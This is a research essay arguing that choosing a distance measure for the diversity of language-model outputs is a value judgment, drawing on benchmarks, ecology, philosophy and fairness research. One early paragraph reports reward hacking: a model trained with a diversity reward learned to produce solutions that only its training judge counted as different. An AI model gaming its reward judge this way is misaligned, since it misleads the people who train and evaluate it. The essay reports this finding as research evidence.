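NoveltyBench, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues published in 2025, treats two answers as the same if a person who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. People labelled pairs of answers by this rule, and the researchers trained a classifier to imitate them. They use the classifier to group a model's answers, and the diversity score is the number of groups. But the right grouping also depends on what the user wants. Two differently worded messages that name a baby "Clara" are the same answer for someone who asked for a baby name, but different answers for someone who asked for help wording a birth announcement.

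DARLING, a training method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a classifier of this kind to group a model's answers by meaning, then gives a higher reward to good answers that differ from the rest. They reported gains in both quality and variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* argues that such work on maths neither defined the kind of diversity it was measuring nor checked the automatic judgments against human ones.

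The same paper tried a similar reward, with a mid-sized Qwen model as the judge. In one version, each correct solution earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in its group. The number of approaches fell by 18% during training as counted by the Qwen judge, but by 38% as counted by GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training. The 38% drop was larger than the drop with no diversity reward. The trained model had learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge treated as different. The experiment used one small model, so larger ones might behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to evaluate a model with the judge used to train it.

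Swapping the judge also matters when it isn't used in training. In the paper, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each counted approaches for the same five versions of a small model. DIVER is another method that rewards variety, in either the text or the equations.

| Training | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Ordinary | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| DIVER, text | 1.52 | 1.76 |
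| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Every kind of training reduces the number of approaches, whether GPT-5.2 or Claude is the judge. But DIVER with equations ranks first among the four trained models under GPT-5.2 and last under Claude. The differences between methods are too small for either ranking to be very reliable.

The number of groups depends on the judge's instructions and on how its judgments are combined. With early versions of the GPT-5.2 prompt, the model separated solutions that differed only in notation or layout, so the researchers told it to merge doubtful cases. Telling it to split them would have raised every count. Cheng and colleagues grouped two answers together if their judge called them similar in both orders, and they also joined groups through chains of similar answers. Suppose one answer recommends a laptop for its price, a second for its price and battery, and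 a third for its battery. If the judge matches the second answer with each of the others, all three form one group, even if it considers the first and third different.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) changes what the embedding represents by embedding components of a story's narrative. It compares stories from ten models and from people, using an automated method to pick the candidate story most like a reference story. For stories written by models, the method picked a human story as the closer match only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time. For nearly all the models, it picked another story by the same model 80% to 90% of the time, compared with 30.8% for human stories and human authors. This supports the finding that models' answers are homogeneous, in this case in their narrative content. But the result still depends on embeddings, because the method used them rather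 than human readers to judge similarity.

### Reporting every defensible choice

Researchers can report results for a range of analysis choices with a specification curve. They list the defensible options at each step of an analysis, run every combination, and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath showing which options produced each one. Readers can see whether the published estimate is typical and which choice changes it most.

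*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) applied this to simulated survey participants. Cummins had language models predict how 85 real people answered two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He tested 252 configurations, which varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much it was told about each person, and how the questions were grouped. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones, depending on the configuration. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24, but raising the temperature to 1.5 changed it to −0.18.

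The human correlation is itself uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants in half, the halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulations differed from the human data (0.26). The choice of configuration still made a large difference in a second study, which re-examined a well-known 2023 paper and found that the match with human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 66 configurations.

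Cummins varied only the model settings and compared response distributions by the Wasserstein distance alone, so these curves don't show how much the choice of distance matters. The robustness checks by Cheng and colleagues come closer. Across changes to the diversity measure, the regression, the prompts and the entropy estimate, they report eight ratios of the slope after fine-tuning to the slope before it. The ratios are 1.68, 2.81, 2.92, 2.93, 3.15, 3.66, 4.60 and 5.2. All are above 1, so the direction is consistent, but the range is wide, with "nearly triples" near the middle. A full curve would test every combination of options instead of mostly changing one at a time. For example, five embeddings, two units of text (whole answers or sentences) and three diversity scores would give 30 estimates.

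The share of estimates that agree depends on which measures the researcher includes, so a large majority doesn't by itself show that a finding is right. If an analysis used 20 search embeddings and one stance classifier, nearly all the estimates would seem to agree, even if only the classifier could tell when two texts disagree.

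## In what sense is choosing a distance a value judgment, and who should make it?

Choosing a distance is a value judgment because it means deciding which differences between answers matter, and how much. The judgment needn't be a moral one. Someone forecasting a referendum cares whether people are for or against the proposal, and that aim largely determines the distance. But people who agree that a chatbot should represent a population fairly may still disagree about which misrepresentations are worst. In that case, the choice of distance is partly a moral question, and it matters who decides.

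### The argument in four steps

1. A score that compares sets of answers needs a cost for each pair of answers.
2. No set of costs is neutral.
3. Which costs are right depends on what the evaluation is for.
4. So whoever chooses the costs makes a judgment about what matters.

No set of distances between answers is neutral, even one that counts every difference equally. Suppose a survey asks what the penalty for shoplifting should be, and the options are a $100 fine, a $200 fine and death. One model's answers match the population's except that 20% move from the $100 fine to the $200 fine. Another's match except that 10% move from the $100 fine to death. Total variation distance counts both kinds of change equally, so it is 0.20 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, which makes the second model the better match. Treating the two changes as equal amounts to a strong opinion about penalties.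 Anyone who thinks that going from a $100 fine to death is more than twice as big a change as doubling the fine would rank the models the other way.

Scores without a cost matrix, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, aren't neutral either, because they also ignore how far apart the options are.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general case against neutral similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that counting shared properties can't show which things are more alike, because if every group of things counts as a property that its members share, any two things share as many properties as any other two. With four answers, for example, each pair belongs to four groups: the pair alone, the pair plus either of the others, and all four. To call one pair more alike than another, someone has to say that some properties are more important,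 and Goodman points out that importance changes with context and interest.

One of his examples is luggage at an airport. A bystander might group the bags by colour and shape, but the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about who owns them. In another, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The first two look most alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person who knew this would group the first with the third.

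The counting argument proves less than Goodman wanted, because we needn't accept that every arbitrary group is a property. His wider conclusion that similarity can't be made precise is also too strong, since Tversky's formula gives exact similarities once someone chooses the features and their weights. But the four-step argument depends only on the fact that someone has to choose them.

Goodman also thought that laboratory measurements of similarity "create rather than reflect" a standard. This seems true of the human ratings that researchers use to test embeddings. When Qiu and colleagues told annotators to ignore layout and length, they were deciding that a good distance should ignore them too.

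### Which attributes count as diversity

Economists faced the same problem when they asked which species to save. In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) showed how to calculate the diversity of a whole collection from the distances between pairs of its members. In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman (1993) applied this method to the world's 15 species of crane and warned that the problem of preserving diversity is "ill defined" until someone specifies how to value diversity.

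Weitzman gave the Siberian crane and the whooping crane the same 35% chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. On his scale of genetic distance, the whooping crane is 29 units from its closest relative and the Siberian crane is 107 units from its own, so losing the Siberian crane would probably reduce diversity more. If distance were based on behaviour or appearance, losing the whooping crane might reduce it more. Weitzman acknowledged that he used genetic distances mainly because someone had already measured them. An evaluator who uses whichever embedding model is easiest to get is also choosing a distance for convenience.

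Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from attributes instead of distances. The diversity of a set S is the total value of every attribute that at least one of its members has, with each attribute counted once:

v(S) = Σ λ_f, summed over all attributes f found in S

Here λ_f is the weight someone gives to attribute f. *Diversity*, a handbook chapter by Nehring and Puppe, illustrates this with whales, rhinos and sharks. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, while whales and sharks both live in the ocean. Suppose each species is worth 10 by itself and being a mammal is worth 3. Whales and rhinos together are then worth 17, because "mammal" counts only once. If living in the ocean is worth nothing, whales and sharks are worth 20 and are the more diverse pair, but if it is worth 5, they are worth 15 and are the less diverse pair. The facts about the animals are the same in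 both cases and don't determine how much living in the ocean should count. Baumgärtner states his position in his title, *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements*.

Pairwise distances can also leave out something an evaluator values. Suppose there are two sets of three answers, and each answer gives two reasons for a policy. In the first set, the reasons are cost and safety, safety and jobs, and jobs and cost. In the second, they are cost and safety, cost and jobs, and cost and fairness. Any two answers in the same set share exactly one reason, so a distance based on shared reasons is the same for every pair. Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score are therefore the same for both sets, even though the first contains three different reasons and the second contains four. An evaluator who cares how many reasons people hear would have to count them directly.

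### The same problem in research on fairness

The closest precedent in machine learning comes from work on discrimination. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined fairness as treating similar people similarly. Write M(x) for the probabilities of each outcome that a system gives to person x. The rule is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how different the two people's probabilities are, for example by total variation, and d is the distance between the two people for the task at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 90% chance of getting the loan, the other must have at least an 80% chance. If they are 0.7 apart, a 20% chance is enough.

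The formula is exact, but most of the moral question depends on how d is chosen. Suppose an applicant has a gap in their work history because they were caring for a parent. The formula allows the bank to treat them much worse than an otherwise similar applicant only if d counts the gap as a large difference.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted the metric to be public and open to debate, and expected that typically a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it. They also discuss adjusting it deliberately. Someone who thinks unequal access to resources hides people's potential could treat the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest from the rest of the population, even if their records differ. Two people could agree on every fact about the applicants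 and still disagree about that adjustment.

Other researchers then had difficulty finding a metric. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a metric had kept individual fairness out of practical use, and *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) called the lack of metrics a major obstacle. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with job applicants. Two applicants each have a year of experience, but the first has a bachelor's degree and the second a master's. Whether the first is closer to the second or to a third applicant depends on how much a degree is worth compared with experience, which the employer may never have decided.

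People can't judge every distance themselves, because even a thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes having experts score a small sample, but notes that no sample can guarantee that the rule holds for everyone. Ilvento's method learns the metric from a human arbiter who is assumed to know the field and to be free of explicit bias, which leaves the moral question to whoever picks the arbiter.

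*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tried to learn a metric from people's judgments about the risk that defendants would reoffend. People find it easier to say which of two cases is closer to a third than to give absolute scores, but such comparisons may be harder to obtain, so the paper suggests that it may be easier to reuse existing absolute judgments. Those past judgments could, however, contain the bias that the metric is supposed to prevent. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) still described the literature on learning such metrics as scarce. Some researchers have avoided specifying a metric by relying on someone to point out unfair treatment, but that person still needs a view about who is similar to whom.

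Fairness researchers had to decide which differences between applicants should count, because they had no ready-made measure of how similar two applicants are. Evaluators of text can easily run a whole evaluation without making that decision, because an embedding model returns a distance for any two answers.

### Errors and choices of target

One objection is that most embedding failures are mistakes that have nothing to do with values. If an evaluator wants to know whether people agree, an embedding that places "It should be legal" closer to the opposite opinion than to a paraphrase is wrong.

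A better model could fix an error in measuring what the evaluator set out to measure, but a disagreement about what to measure would remain even if every measurement were perfect. In *From metrics to meaning*, Newman and Peres-Neto draw a similar line in ecology between technical disputes, such as how to standardize samples, and disputes about values, such as how much rare species should count. Someone who has set out to protect rare species would be making a mistake if they chose a parameter value that gives them almost no weight. Newman and Peres-Neto therefore go too far when they write that there is no right or wrong value for that parameter.

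The image captions looked half as diverse in Swahili as in German, although they described the same pictures. If the aim was to measure content, that difference is mostly an error. The disagreement over Russian news texts in El Assadi and colleagues' study is harder to classify, because the original labellers may have been judging whether two texts reported the same event, and the annotator whether they contained the same information. If so, they were judging different things, and neither made an error.

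To distinguish an error in the distance from a disagreement about values, an evaluator can write down what the distance should measure before looking at any scores, then collect pairs of answers whose similarity people who accept that target agree on. If the distance gets those pairs wrong, it is in error. Deciding how much error to accept is also a value judgment. A low average error may not be acceptable if most of the errors affect speakers of one dialect.

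### When the style changes and the content doesn't

Research on AI writing assistants shows how much can depend on the target. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. They scored each text's complexity from five features, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words, and then measured how much the scores varied from text to text.

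They report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although the increase could be due to chance.

The content, by contrast, seemed to survive. The cosine similarity between a text and its rewritten version was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers don't report the cosine similarity of unrelated texts for comparison, and texts that express opposite opinions can have similar embeddings. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs themselves and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. But whether two texts have the same content depends on the reader. In one example, a captive describes leather bindings that hold their wrists and ankles to a wooden chair. When asked to make the passage more concise,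 GPT-3.5 left out the leather, the wrists, the ankles and the wood, which a novelist might consider part of the content.

Someone comparing opinions could reasonably conclude that rewriting removed little diversity, while someone studying how people write would conclude that it removed a lot. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten ones. For the party affiliation of members of the US Congress, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where guessing would give 0.49. The errors leaned toward one party, with the classifiers mistaking Republicans for Democrats more often than before.

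People can disagree about whether that loss is bad, and a better embedding wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Sourati and colleagues point out that such cues help researchers study identity and mental health but also make surveillance and discrimination easier.

### Deciding by task when sameness is a problem

An evaluator can also set a different target for each kind of request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, define what counts as a meaningful difference for eight kinds of task. These are five of their examples:

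| Request | What counts as a meaningful difference |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | A different way of solving the problem |
| Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view or perspective |

In a test of these definitions on 105 pairs of answers, 11 people judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and 11 others made the same judgment with the definition for the task in front of them. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, which suggests that people adjust their standards to the task without being told to.

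Language models given the definitions correlated with the first group's verdicts at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance. The gap was widest on questions with one correct answer, at 1.00 compared with 0.43 for embedding distance. On creative writing, the definitions gave no clear advantage, since the embedding scored 0.79 and the three language models scored between 0.67 and 0.87. Each kind of task had only 15 pairs, and the study left out maths problems because the annotators weren't trained in maths.

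The definitions also help in making a model's answers more varied. When Jain and colleagues used general methods for increasing variety, such as asking for "a different answer", models gave an average of two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. With instructions suited to the task, the three commercial models they tested gave a single answer to those questions, and their answers to open-ended questions became more varied.

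Jain and colleagues use these results to dispute the common view that more diversity means lower quality. GPT-4o's trade-off was large when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a general reward model, but it nearly disappeared when they used their own definitions of diversity and a quality checklist written for each prompt. The trade-off was more noticeable for the smaller open-weight models, which often misclassified the type of task.

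This shows that the size of the trade-off depends on how researchers measure it, but not that the trade-off was an illusion. The comparison changed the measures of both diversity and quality, so either change could explain the result. The new method also prompted the model for the same differences that the judges were looking for, such as tone, genre and point of view in creative writing. That is fair if users want those differences, and the user study is some evidence that they do. But an evaluator who cared about something else, such as whether the stories had different morals, might still find a trade-off.

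### When every distance gives the same result

Another objection is that the choice of distance is harmless if the conclusion holds under every distance. Sometimes this can be proved. Suppose model C makes the same mistakes as model B, but only a share t as large, so that its distribution is

C = (1 − t) × population + t × B

To turn the population into C, we can leave a share 1 − t of people where they are and move the rest exactly as we would to reach B. This costs t times as much as going all the way to B, and the cheapest plan can't cost more than that. Therefore

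W(population, C) ≤ t × W(population, B)

whatever the costs are, provided that staying put is free. In the education example, Model B moved 20% of people from "a top priority" to "should not be done". A model that moved only 10% would be at most half as far from the public under any costs, so nobody would need to argue about them. The two models in the four-option example made different mistakes, which is why changing the costs could reverse their order.

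Such a proof is rarely available for free text, so "every distance" means every distance that someone has tried. The objection is strongest when those distances measure different things. Davey and colleagues found that one model's repeated answers are more alike than different people's answers, whether they compared the answers with any of three embedding models or by counting shared character strings. The choice of distance probably doesn't affect whether a study finds that gap, but it does affect how large the measured gap is, which matters to anyone who wants to set a limit on how repetitive a model may be.

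Agreement is also no help if every distance leaves out the difference that someone cares about, such as stance.

### Who could set the distance

At present, whoever runs the evaluation usually chooses the distance, and the developers who chose the embedding model's training pairs indirectly shape it. This takes almost no extra work and makes results easy to reproduce. But someone who trained a model for search had no reason to consider which opinions are far apart, and a company that scores its own chatbot could pick the distance that gives it the best score. Dwork and colleagues wanted someone other than the company to set the metric because they worried about a similar conflict of interest.

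Experts, such as the teachers in Nam and colleagues' study, can see differences that other people would miss. But their time is expensive, and knowing a subject doesn't give them special authority over what should matter to the public.

The people an evaluation is about could set the distance through votes or comparisons. This may not take much effort, since Blair and colleagues needed only about 50 comparisons per topic to learn a useful distance. But votes on statements show what people agree with, not necessarily which misrepresentations they would mind most. Averaging people's responses can also erase a difference that matters to a minority.

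Suppose a survey asks whether a government should provide services in a minority language automatically or only on request. The 90% of people who don't speak the language place the two options 0.1 apart, and the 10% who do speak it place them 0.9 apart. The average distance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which hardly penalizes a model that confuses the two options. A separate score for each group would reveal the problem. Dwork and colleagues considered going further by letting each user choose from a menu of metrics, but left open whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people.

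Researchers can also report several distances, in line with Newman and Peres-Neto's call to use more than one measure and be open about the values behind each. Researchers then don't have to choose just one, but someone still has to decide which distances to include, and readers have to work out which one suits their purpose. Reporting several distances also doesn't work when a decision requires a single number. A developer who rewards a model for diversity during training has to combine the distances somehow, and choosing the weights is a value judgment too.

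How widely a developer should consult others about the distance depends on the stakes. A developer that wants a chatbot to tell a wider range of jokes can reasonably choose the distance itself and publish it. If a developer claims that its chatbot represents a country's opinions, people in that country, including groups small enough to be outvoted, should have a say in which differences count. Experts are better placed to check whether the distance measures those differences correctly.
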